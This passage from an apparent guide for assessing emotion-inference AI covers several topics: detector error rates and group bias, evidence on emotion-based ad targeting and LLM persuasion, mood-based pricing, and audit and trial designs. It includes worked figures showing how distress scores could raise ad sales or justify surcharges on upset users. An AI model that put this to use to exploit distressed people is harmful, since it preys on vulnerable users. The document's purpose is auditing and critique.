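*E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026) tests multimodal models, which combine inputs such as images, video and sound. It distinguishes the emotion that material expresses from the emotion it evokes in viewers, and Emotion-Qwen did somewhat better on expressed emotion. A sad scene can amuse its viewers, so an advertiser needs to know which kind of emotion a vendor has measured.

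### Errors that differ between groups

A detector's average accuracy can hide the fact that it works for one group and not another. These differences are partly cultural. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read as a threat the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks label fear. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found more agreement, with closely similar meanings for 21 of 28 dimensions of expression. But this is agreement among onlookers, who can all be wrong about what the person feels.

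Cowen and colleagues found that a model trained on American faces did worse on Japanese ones, and vice versa. Much of the loss disappeared when they adjusted for how intensely people in each country express emotion. Expressions of joy, disgust and some other emotions looked stronger in North America and Europe, so a distress threshold set on American users could miss Japanese users who feel just as bad. But the Japanese sample had only 61 people, which is weak support for a national correction factor.

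The best-known evidence on race is Lauren Rhue's 2018 study of photographs of professional basketball players. The commercial service Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players with similar smiles. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Rhue had no record of how the players felt, so she could show that the services rated similar faces differently by race, but not whether their error rates differed.

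Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues reported in *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) that language models tend to attribute anger to men and sadness to women in response to the same event. A companion app with this bias might misread a woman's justified anger as sadness and try to soothe her. Ifländer and colleagues argue that if software persistently misreads people, they may begin to censor what they express, and perhaps what they let themselves feel.

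Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's earlier marketing, which described emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 the company announced that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service, citing the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and demographic groups. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had until June 2023. The withdrawal covered one face product, and the language and voice models that other companies now sell raise the same questions.

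### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good scores can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 5% of sessions in the example app involve real distress. This is the base rate. The detector has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of distressed sessions, and 90% specificity, meaning that it leaves 90% of the other sessions unflagged. Out of 1,000 sessions:

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
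|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged sessions, about 30%, are actually distressed. This share is the positive predictive value. It is low because there are so many calm sessions that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more alarms than the distressed sessions do. If only 1% of sessions were distressed, about 7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

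Overall accuracy hides this. The detector is right in 895 of 1,000 sessions, or 89.5%. A program that never flagged anyone would score 95% and be useless. An assessor should therefore ask for sensitivity, specificity and the base rate of distress in the vendor's test sample. A vendor that tests on a sample in which half the sessions are distressed will report a positive predictive value of 89%, but the value will be much lower among real users, where only 5% of sessions are.

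Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the product does with the inference. Showing a crisis line to 95 people who don't need it takes only a moment of their attention, so the ten distressed people the software missed are the greater concern. Storing "prone to distress" in those 95 people's profiles is more serious, because it leaves an unsupported label on record.

### Inaccurate is not the same as harmless

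Emotion inference can harm people even when it is wrong. Someone given the wrong label might get a patronising reply, lose a job or not be shown a crisis line. Critics sometimes call emotion inference pseudoscience, but even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the software can't exploit people's feelings.

An inaccurate score can also be profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of distressed users buy a sponsored product, compared with 2% of other users. About 3.2% of the flagged sessions above would then lead to a purchase, compared with 2.0% of the rest. An advertiser who paid only for flagged sessions would make over 50% more sales per advertisement, even though seven in ten flags were wrong. A company setting discounts can profit from an imperfect score for the same reason. The score only has to be slightly better than chance across many users to be useful to the business,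 even though each user has an interest in it being right about them.

Better accuracy would remove the objection that the inferences are unreliable, but strengthen objections about exploitation and privacy. With 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the positive predictive value in the example would rise from 30% to 83%. That would help both a crisis line and a predatory advertiser. It would also reduce privacy, because a correct guess about a feeling that someone chose to hide reveals more than a wrong one. The recitals of the EU AI Act raise concerns about the scientific basis of emotion inference, but a rule based on those concerns alone would become harder to justify as the technology improved.

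Some writers therefore look for an objection that does not depend on error rates. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, defends "affective sovereignty", the claim that people have final authority over the meaning of their own emotions. Inoshita credits the term to Kim, who defended the idea on ethical grounds, but tries to derive the claim from the limits of measurement.

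The argument begins with disagreement among annotators. Suppose half of annotators would call a message sad and half would call it tired. Three annotators chosen at random will agree unanimously a quarter of the time. When they do, the dataset records a label that looks certain, and a model trained on it can be confident where people are evenly split. Hiring more annotators would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it. Inoshita adds a normative premise, that a system that cannot recover something must not have the authority to determine it. The authority goes to the person who has the emotion, because that person knows its context best.

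The statistical part is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the premise. The distribution describes what annotators would say, so the user does not necessarily know better just because software cannot recover it. Users can misjudge their own feelings. Inoshita also allows a system limited authority where the remaining ambiguity is negligible, so the principle only partly covers the clearest cases of distress.

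Affective sovereignty is a good reason not to tell a user "you are sad" as though the matter were settled, and it supports Picard's old proposal to show people what the computer has inferred. But it does not by itself determine what a company may do with an estimate that the user accepts. A company could let users correct every label and still use the scores to time its advertisements.

### The example app

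For the companion app, the assessor would ask users immediately after a session how distressed they feel, with an option to decline. The sample has to include unflagged sessions, because asking only flagged users measures the positive predictive value but not how much distress the software missed. If users are distressed in 5% of sessions, 2,000 answers would include about 100 reports of distress, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. A group that makes up a tenth of users would contribute only about ten of those reports, and its estimated sensitivity could be off by 25 points, so the assessor should sample smaller groups more heavily and report sensitivity and specificity for each group.

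The most distressed users may be the least likely to answer. The assessor can check for this by comparing the scores of users who answered and users who declined. If the detector performed as in the worked example and each of the app's million users had one session a month, it would flag 135,000 people each month, 95,000 of them wrongly, and miss 10,000 who were in distress.

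## Measuring the effect on advertising and persuasion

An advertisement may sell because it is moving, because it suits the viewer's personality, or because it arrives when the viewer is in a receptive mood. Only adaptation to mood needs a live estimate of how someone feels, and it has by far the least evidence behind it. Arguments about emotion-aware targeting often rely on studies of emotional advertisements or personality matching, but an emotional advertisement can work without anyone knowing how viewers felt beforehand, and personality doesn't change with a passing mood.

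### Emotional content

Emotion helps advertisements hold an audience. In *Emotion-induced engagement in internet video ads* (2012), Teixeira, Wedel and Pieters recorded the faces and eye movements of 50 people, mostly students, as they watched 28 video advertisements that they could skip at any time. Joy and surprise both reduced skipping, and joy reduced it more. Surprise did more than joy to focus viewers' eyes on the same part of the screen. Emotion accounted for 72% of the variation in skipping that the statistical model explained. The researchers had chosen half the advertisements to evoke joy or surprise, so the figure reflects favourable conditions. It also concerns watching, and people who watch an advertisement may not buy the product.

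In *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) measured purchase intent, which is a little closer to sales. In front of a webcam, 1,223 people in four countries each watched ten advertisements from a set of 170. They rated how likely they were to buy each brand at least three days before watching and again afterwards. A model then used the average facial reaction to each advertisement to predict whether it would score above the median for liking and for purchase intent. The model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen above-median advertisement ahead of a below-median one, so guessing would score 0.5. The headline scores are 0.85 for liking and 0.78 for purchase intent, but these match the results for the intentionally amusing advertisements. Across all the advertisements, the scores were 0.84 and about 0.75.

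Liking and purchase intent were almost unrelated (correlation of 0.07), so an advertisement that makes people smile may not make them want the product. Smiles seemed to help most when the brand appeared just before the smiling peaked. The study also made predictions about whole advertisements rather than individual viewers. Nearly half of the recordings contained no detectable expression, and the method worked because it averaged over about 72 viewers per advertisement. The study used software from El Kaliouby's company, Affectiva, which had a stake in the result.

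Results for other outcomes are mixed. *Why Do Some Advertisements Get Shared More Than Others?* (2020), also a facial-coding study, linked high-arousal emotions to more sharing and low-arousal ones to less. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments on conversations about charitable giving, in which researchers varied an agent's emotional language and personality. This affected people's trust in the agent and their empathy, but did not consistently change their decisions to donate.

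The largest experiment on emotional content tested posts from friends, not advertisements. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. For each group's controls, it hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, found that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by 0.1 percentage points, and people who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points.

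Both effects are tiny, with a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning the groups differed by one fiftieth of a standard deviation. If word use followed a bell curve, a random person from the group shown fewer positive posts would use fewer positive words than a random control about 50.6% of the time. Word counts are also an imperfect guide to feelings, since people may copy the tone of the posts around them. Kramer and colleagues reply that mimicry alone cannot explain why hiding positive posts also made people use more negative words. That is a fair point, but this increase was even smaller (d = 0.001).

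The Facebook experiment supports the claim that emotional content affects people slightly. It did not test the effect of adapting content to their mood, because Facebook did not choose what to hide based on how each user felt that day.

### Matching a message to a trait

The best-known field evidence for personality matching comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used a database linking Facebook Likes to personality questionnaire scores and aimed advertisements at people whose Likes were associated with particular traits. For example, liking "Stargate" correlated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

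In the largest of three experiments, a British beauty retailer's advertisements reached 3.1 million women. Some advertisements suited extraverts and others introverts, and each kind ran for both audiences. Of the roughly 1.58 million women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of the 1.55 million who saw a mismatched one. This difference is the source of the often repeated "50% more purchases", and it amounts to one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. Matching made no difference to clicks.

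A second experiment promoted a crossword app to 84,176 people, with ads matched to their openness to experience, a taste for novelty over convention. Users who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app, and the effect came mostly from people low in openness. The third experiment compared two messages for a puzzle game among 534,250 users of similar games, who were introverted on average. The tailored message read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" and raised the odds of installation by 15%. Matz and colleagues count this as matching a trait, introversion, but the wording appeals at least as much to a state, tiredness after work. Nobody had measured whether the recipients were tired.

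Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's own delivery system might have produced the difference. An advertiser picks an audience, but the platform decides which members of it see the advertisement, and favours those it predicts will respond. Suppose that only keen shoppers buy, and that the matched and mismatched advertisements are equally persuasive. If the system shows the matched advertisement to a group that is 60% keen shoppers, and the mismatched one to an equally large group that is 40% keen shoppers, the matched advertisement will still get 50% more purchases.

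In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and her colleagues accepted that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought them highly unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The dispute was hard to settle at the time because outsiders could not see which users had been shown which ads.

Later data from inside Meta show that the problem is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two or more versions of a campaign. It checked whether the people who saw each version were alike in age, sex, activity and the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a user for ad ranking. A quarter of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, five times as many as chance would produce. In 22% of comparisons,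 the gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations.

Meta's "Lift" tests, which compare showing an advertisement with not showing it, did not have this problem. Users in the control group go through the same auction, and the system removes the test advertisement only at the last moment, so the algorithm treats both groups alike. Among 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16% of gaps between the groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, which has an interest in defending its tools, but the A/B result is unfavorable to the company.

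Researchers can reduce the imbalance by giving every version identical objectives, budgets, bids and placements. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance where advertisers had done this, although only 20 existing tests and one of their own qualified. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on comments beneath advertisements, also set the platform to maximise the number of people reached rather than engagement, which should make the algorithm less selective about who sees each version.

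This evidence does not prove that ad delivery explains the 2017 results, because Facebook's system has changed since then and the published data cannot separate the effect of delivery from that of personality matching. It is reasonable to believe that personality matching had some effect on purchases, but the 50% figure is much less certain.

### Language models and personal data

A language model can write a different message for every reader, which removes most of the cost of personalisation. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much personalisation adds to persuasion.

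In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated a social or political proposition for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) than in debates between two people without it. This is equivalent to GPT-4 winning 64% of debates, or 1.81/(1 + 1.81), only where the two opponents were not equally persuasive, a condition that news reports often omitted.

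Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. The published results imply an increase of about 49% in the odds, which was only just significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters gained nothing from the same information. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many participants argued for a position they did not believe, which they may have given up more easily than a real conviction.

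Larger experiments found smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on about 77,000 people. They tried personalising replies by giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations with personal details, and using a second model to select the reply best suited to the person. Personalisation moved opinions by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, without reference to the individual, could raise its persuasiveness by half. The most effective methods tended to make models include more information in their answers. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) likewise found that microtargeted messages were no more persuasive than a single generic one.

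By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that ChatGPT messages matched to a psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Where matching does work, warning people about it may not protect them much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that political advertisements tailored to personality kept their advantage even when pop-up warnings accompanied them.

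In *LLM-Generated Ads* (December 2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues showed 400 people a one-line advertisement for an invented phone, written by a person or by GPT-3.5 to appeal to people high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. After seeing GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. After its neuroticism advertisement, people high in neuroticism gave a lower rating than everyone else, 3.77 compared with 4.15, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

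The openness result is weaker than it looks because it compares different people's reactions to the same advertisement, and people who like novelty may be keener on any new phone. A better test would compare how the same kind of person reacts to matched and unmatched advertisements. Still, the lack of any apparent benefit for the trait closest to "prone to distress" is interesting. A second study, with 800 people, replaced personalisation with general appeals such as expert endorsement. Participants preferred the AI-generated advertisements to human-made ones by 59% to 41%.

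### Adapting to a person's present mood

No published field trial appears to have randomly assigned people to advertising that adapts to their mood in real time and then measured what they bought. Companies run thousands of other experiments privately, and may have run such trials without publishing the results.

The research that sounds closest to emotion-aware targeting mostly adapts to the emotion in videos and advertisements, not to the viewer's own. In 2017, *Affect Recognition in Ads with Application to Computational Advertising* identified only one system that used emotion to model the context of an advertisement, CAVVA, which estimates the valence and arousal of the scenes in a video and chooses which advertisements to insert and where. *Evaluating Content-centric vs User-centric Ad Affect Recognition* (2017) reports a user study in which better estimates of the advertisements' emotions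 led to better recall and a more pleasant viewing experience. *Affective Computational Advertising Based on Perceptual Metrics* (2022) draws on research into how a programme's mood affects people's judgement of the advertisements in it. This work has some bearing on viewers' moods, since a sad film probably makes its audience sadder, but CAVVA would insert the same advertisement whether a viewer was weeping or bored.

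The closest match for conversation is *Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 study of language models that covertly adapt their persuasion to physiological signals. It treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, which is sensible given the donation experiments above, but neither outcome is a purchase. Aura, the webcam tutor, also adapts to a person's current state, but its small trial involved no sales. No version of Aura changed its style at random, so we cannot tell whether participants benefited from the sensing or just from the variety in style.

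Emotion-aware targeting could make advertising more persuasive, because a tired or lonely person may resist less and a well-timed offer of comfort may be hard to refuse. It could also have little effect, because estimates of mood are often wrong and distress might make people ignore advertisements altogether. Current evidence does not favour either view, so an assessor should treat a vendor's figure for "emotional uplift" as unsupported until the vendor produces a trial.

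### Facebook and the teenagers

The most famous allegation of mood targeting is based on documents and testimony, not experiments. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff in Australia had prepared for a large bank. It described how Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people, some still at school, felt stressed, anxious, defeated or worthless.

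Facebook called the report misleading. It said that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state, that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It added that the data were anonymous and aggregated, but admitted that the research had bypassed its usual review process.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, gave a different account to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company identified when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and told advertisers. In one of her examples, a beauty company might want to reach a girl when she deletes a selfie. Meta said her testimony was false.

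Both sides accept that Facebook staff analysed teenagers' emotions and described the results to an advertiser. They disagree about whether anyone used the analysis to place advertisements, and no public record settles that. Facebook's 2017 denial covered only a "tool" offered to advertisers, and a system that learns from clicks could reach teenagers at unhappy moments without one. Even if everything Wynn-Williams said is true, her account does not show whether the advertisements worked better. An assessor who finds a similar sales document should ask for the delivery logs and the results of any accompanying experiments.

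### A trial with three arms

To find out whether adapting to mood changes what people buy, an assessor should ask the company to assign users at random to one of three versions of the product:

- **No adaptation:** everyone gets the ordinary suggestion.
- **Random label:** the software adapts to a label that has nothing to do with the user.
- **Inferred state:** the software adapts to the user's own score.

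The random labels should be made by shuffling the real labels among the users in that arm. The special suggestion then appears exactly as often as it does when the software uses the true scores, and the only difference is which users see it.

Most companies would leave out the arm that assigns messages at random, which makes the result ambiguous. Suppose an app shows a warmly worded suggestion to users it scores as "distressed", and purchases rise. Distressed people may be especially open to warmth, but everyone may prefer the warm wording, or any change from the usual format may attract attention. In the last two cases, the company could have sold just as much without inferring anyone's feelings.

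A little algebra makes this precise. Let g be the change in a user's chance of buying when the special suggestion replaces the ordinary one, and let f be the share of users whom the software flags. Then

(inferred arm) − (random arm) = f(1 − f) × [average g of flagged users − average g of unflagged users]

The difference is zero whenever the suggestion works equally well on both groups, however well it works. In the following invented example, 2% of users normally buy, and the software flags 13.5% of all users, as in the distress detector example. The special suggestion adds 1.5 percentage points for the people it affects.

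| Arm | Purchases if it affects only flagged users | Purchases if it affects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Random label | 2.03% | 2.20% |
| Inferred state | 2.20% | 2.20% |

A company that ran only the top and bottom rows would see the same rise from 2.0% to 2.2% in both columns.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used a similar design for demographic and political traits. GPT-4 wrote messages targeted to a participant's true attributes, messages targeted to false ones, and untargeted messages. On support for NATO, true targeting moved opinion by 5.6 percentage points, false targeting by 1.0 and the untargeted message by 8.4. Averaged over four issues, the shifts were 4.8 points for true targeting, 3.1 for false and 6.2 for none, and true targeting did not differ significantly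 from either alternative. An assessor therefore also needs an arm without adaptation, because comparing true with false targeting doesn't show whether targeting works better than an untargeted message. False labels also create a sharper contrast with true ones than random labels do, because a random label is sometimes right.

The language model may react to a user's mood even without the score, in which case all three arms of the trial adapt. The component that picks the suggestion should therefore receive only the user's request, and the assessor can use a paired-input test to confirm that emotional wording no longer changes its choice. If an outside advertising partner chooses the suggestions, its algorithm may also show them to different kinds of users in each arm. To keep the groups comparable, the analysis should then count the purchases of everyone assigned to each arm, including people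 who never saw a suggestion, as a Lift test does.

Consent needs more care than Facebook gave it in 2012. After the contagion study appeared, Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, issued an expression of concern that the data collection may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook had relied on its terms of use for consent. As a private company, it did not have to follow the US rules for research on human subjects, and Cornell University, where two of the authors worked, had decided that the experiment fell outside its review programme.

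A mood trial is easier to justify if the company already adapts its suggestions to users' distress, because two of the three arms then stop the practice for the people in them. If the company doesn't already do this, an assessor should hesitate before asking it to target distressed users with advertisements just to measure the effect.

### How many people the trial needs

Purchases are rare, so the trial has to be large. To compare purchase rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each arm should be about

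n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the sum in brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0215 = 0.0411 and the squared difference is 0.000004. The required sample is about 81,000 people per arm, or 243,000 for all three.

That is the minimum. Comparing every pair of arms requires the same correction as measuring several outcomes in a paired-input test, which raises the requirement to about 108,000 people per arm. The comparison with the random arm can also involve a smaller gap. The gap in the left-hand column of the table is 0.175 percentage points, which requires about 106,000 people per arm even at the ordinary threshold. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so half the gap requires roughly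 four times as many people. A vendor's finding of "no effect" among 5,000 users is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

The trial needs far fewer participants if the company calculates the distress score in every arm but uses it only where the design requires it, because the assessor can then analyze flagged users alone. If the special suggestion raises their purchase rate from 2.0% to 3.5%, detecting the increase takes about 1,900 flagged users in each of two arms, which requires enrolling about 14,000 people per arm. The random arm is still necessary because it includes unflagged users who received the special suggestion by chance, and their purchases show whether it works on them too.

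### The example app

The companion app has a million monthly users, so it could run the full trial, with 108,000 people per arm, on about a third of them. The crisis line should work normally in every arm. The company should record refunds and cancellations along with purchases, since the harm may be a sale that the user regrets a week later. Asking users whether they felt pressured is a poor substitute, because in research cited by Meguellati and colleagues, people often failed to notice undisclosed advertisements in a chatbot's replies.

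If the result matched the left-hand column of the table, adaptation would bring in about 2,000 extra purchases a month, all from the 135,000 users the software flags. Only 40,000 of those users would be in distress. To learn whether the extra purchases come from them or from users flagged by mistake, the assessor would have to ask a sample of flagged users in each arm how they feel, before they see any suggestion.

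## Checking whether prices and offers depend on mood

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing when serving them costs the same. A cinema does it openly by selling cheaper tickets to students, who tend to be willing to pay less than other adults and can prove their status with a student card. Online subscriptions are easy to price this way because each one belongs to a single account, so nobody can buy it cheaply and resell it.

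A price based on mood differs from a student discount because it could change for the same person from $10 on Monday to $14 on Thursday. Anyone who knew this would wait for a lower price before subscribing, so the scheme works only if the company keeps it secret.

An upset person might value a product more, compare fewer alternatives before paying, or respond differently to a discount. Most of the experiments concern how mood affects the value people place on a product.

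### Sadness and willingness to pay

The best-known experiment is *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* by Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, published in 2004. The researchers showed 199 people, mostly students, a short film clip that was sad, disgusting or neutral. In what seemed to be a separate study, half of them chose between a set of highlighter pens and cash, at 28 amounts from $0.50 to $14. The other half already had the pens and chose whether to sell them at each amount. One choice, picked at random, was carried out, so nobody gained by exaggerating.

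Sadness raised how much cash people would forgo to get the pens and lowered the price at which owners would sell them. Disgust lowered both. Because both emotions are unpleasant, a product that estimates only valence could not distinguish them, even though they had opposite effects on how much people would give up for a new purchase. Lerner and colleagues attribute the sadness result to a wish to change one's circumstances. If they are right, sadness could also make an existing subscriber more likely to cancel.

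In *Misery is not Miserly* (Cryder, Lerner and colleagues, 2008), 33 people bid for a water bottle out of their $10 payment. Sad participants offered $2.11 on average and neutral ones $0.56. The effect appeared only among self-focused participants, those who used "I", "me", "my" and "myself" often in a short essay. A companion app could count the same words, and its users probably use them often. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to be self-focused, so something else about those participants may explain the difference.

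The main replication found a smaller and more believable effect. *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) tested 111 students using different films and a water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 and neutral ones at $5.35, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Offering popcorn, which might have consoled them, made no difference. Combining this result with the 2004 result gave an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. A more conservative calculation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

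All of these studies were small. If the true effect is 0.43, an experiment needs about 85 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 2004 study had about 33 per group, the 2018 study about 55 and the 2008 study about 16. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, which probably accounts for much of the very large gap in the 2008 result. Lerner co-wrote all three papers. Garg and colleagues called for larger tests in several laboratories, with people other than North American students.

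Each experiment offered one cheap item on the spot, so none of them could show whether sad people compare fewer prices. *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (Lerner, Li and Weber, 2013) provides some evidence about discounts that require patience. The typical sad participant would accept 13% to 34% less money immediately rather than wait three months for a larger payment. A sad user might similarly turn down a cheaper annual plan and pay more by the month. A sad film is milder and briefer than a bereavement, though, and nobody has established that real distress affects an app's customers in the same way.

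### A revenue example

Even a modest effect of mood on willingness to pay can be worth money. In an invented example, an app has 100 potential subscribers, 80 calm and 20 upset, and serving one more subscriber costs nothing. At $10, 50% of the calm users and 70% of the upset ones subscribe. At $14, the shares fall to 30% and 60%.

| Prices | Calm buyers | Upset buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
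| $10 for everyone | 40 | 14 | $540 |
| $14 for everyone | 24 | 12 | $504 |
| $14 for upset users, $10 for calm ones | 40 | 12 | $568 |
| $14 for users the detector flags, $10 for the rest | 38.4 | 12.4 | $556 |

The better single price is $10. Charging upset users $14 raises revenue by 5.2% if the company can identify them perfectly. The last row uses the distress detector from the accuracy section, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 16 of the upset users and 8 of the calm ones, and the gain falls to 3.0%.

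Nobody in this example pays less than before. Twelve flagged users still subscribe and each pay $4 more, which brings in an extra $48. The company loses $32 because 3.2 others who would have subscribed at $10 no longer do, leaving the gain of $16. A fifth of the extra $48 comes from calm users whom the software wrongly flagged as upset.

The detector has to be fairly good for the surcharge to pay. Charging an upset user $14 rather than $10 brings in an extra $1.40 on average (0.6 × 14 − 0.7 × 10). Charging a calm user $14 loses $0.80. If a share p of flagged users is really upset, the company gains only when

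1.40p − 0.80(1 − p) > 0, or p > 36%

In this example p is 67% because one user in five is upset. At the 5% base rate used earlier, only 30% of the same detector's flags would be correct, and the surcharge would lose money. A seller adding a surcharge needs a higher p than an advertiser does, because a badly aimed surcharge drives away a paying customer.

### When personal prices help poorer buyers

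The industry argues that personal prices let companies offer discounts to people who could not otherwise afford the product, and this can happen. Suppose that 60 of an app's 100 users are well off, and that 65% of them would subscribe at $10 and 60% at $14. The other 40 are poorer, and 40% of them would subscribe at $10 but only 10% at $14. A single price of $14 brings in $560, compared with $550 at $10, so the company would choose $14. If it keeps that price for the well-off users and offers the poorer users $10, revenue rises to $664, 12 more of the poorer users subscribe, and nobody pays more.

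Charging groups different prices raises total subscriptions sold from 40 to 52 in the income example but lowers them from 54 to 50.8 in the mood example. Economists have shown that, when an extra unit costs the same to supply to any buyer, such pricing can increase the combined benefit to buyers and seller only if total sales rise.

The industry has evidence on its side. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers are businesses. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers would have paid less, although customers as a whole would have been worse off.

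This is a weak defence of pricing by mood. Sadness is a poor indicator of income, and where the two are linked, such as after a job loss, a surcharge for distress falls on people with less money. A company that wants to help poorer users can let them apply for a discount.

### What companies are known to have done

As of December 2026, no regulator or researcher appears to have publicly confirmed that a company set a price based on an inferred emotion. Companies do have the tools to set prices based on other behaviour.

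In July 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to eight companies, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, McKinsey and the pricing-software firm Revionics. These orders demand information for a study and don't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Staff published initial findings in January 2025. The companies' tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history, abandoned shopping carts and even mouse movements, and the firms that staff examined had at least 250 clients in total. To protect confidential information, staff illustrated the findings with hypothetical cases, such as a shop that identifies a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings therefore show what the software can do, but not how often anyone paid more because of it. Mouse movements can carry signs of emotion, so these tools would need little technical change to infer mood.

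The best-known recent price tests did not involve personal data, as far as anyone has established. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, published an investigation in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on Instacart, a delivery service. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some had as many as five at the same shop at the same time. The highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said that it had assigned prices at random and had not used personal or behavioural data, and it ended the tests later that month. (The $60 million settlement that Instacart reached with the FTC in the same month concerned other matters, such as claims of free delivery.)

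Random price tests are still relevant to mood because a company would use them to learn the numbers in the revenue example. If an app shows random prices and also logs a distress score, an analyst can compare how calm and upset users respond to each price. An assessor who finds the price tests and distress scores in the same database should ask whether anyone has made that comparison.

A company can also know that a temporary state affects what people will pay and choose not to use that knowledge to set prices. In 2016 Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, said that riders whose phone batteries were nearly dead were more likely to accept a higher fare. He added that Uber did not use battery level to set fares.

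### An audit with matched accounts

To check whether a price depends on mood, an assessor can extend the paired-input test from single requests to whole accounts. The accounts in each pair have the same location, device type, sign-up date and subscription plan. The assessor sends messages expressing distress from one account, picked at random, and neutral messages of the same length at the same times from the other. If the distressed messages were more frequent, or sent only at night, a price difference may reflect usage and not emotion. The conversations should continue for a couple of weeks before the price check, in case the software averages emotion scores over time.

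Some pairs should consist of two neutral accounts. Their prices would also differ if the company were running random tests like Instacart's, so the price gap between distressed and neutral accounts has to be larger than that variation to suggest that prices depend on mood.

The advertised price is the least likely place to find a difference. A company can show everyone $10 and vary the discounts. If the list price is L and a share q of accounts receives a discount of size d, the average price offered is

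L(1 − qd)

Suppose that 40% of neutral accounts receive 30% off a $10 subscription, but only 10% of distressed accounts do. The average price offered is then $8.80 for neutral accounts and about 10% higher, $9.70, for distressed ones, even though no screen shows a surcharge.

The testers therefore have to follow subscriptions from sign-up to cancellation or renewal. They should record when each offer arrives, because an offer made just after a tearful conversation differs from the same offer on a quiet morning, even at the same price. They should also record how long each offer lasts, which plan the app preselects, and the length of any free trial. They should press "cancel", since many companies save their best discount for people who are leaving, and let some subscriptions run until renewal.

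This test needs far fewer accounts than a trial of purchases because offers are more common than sales. If a discount appears 40% of the time for one kind of account and 25% of the time for the other, about 150 accounts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the sample-size formula used for the advertising trial.

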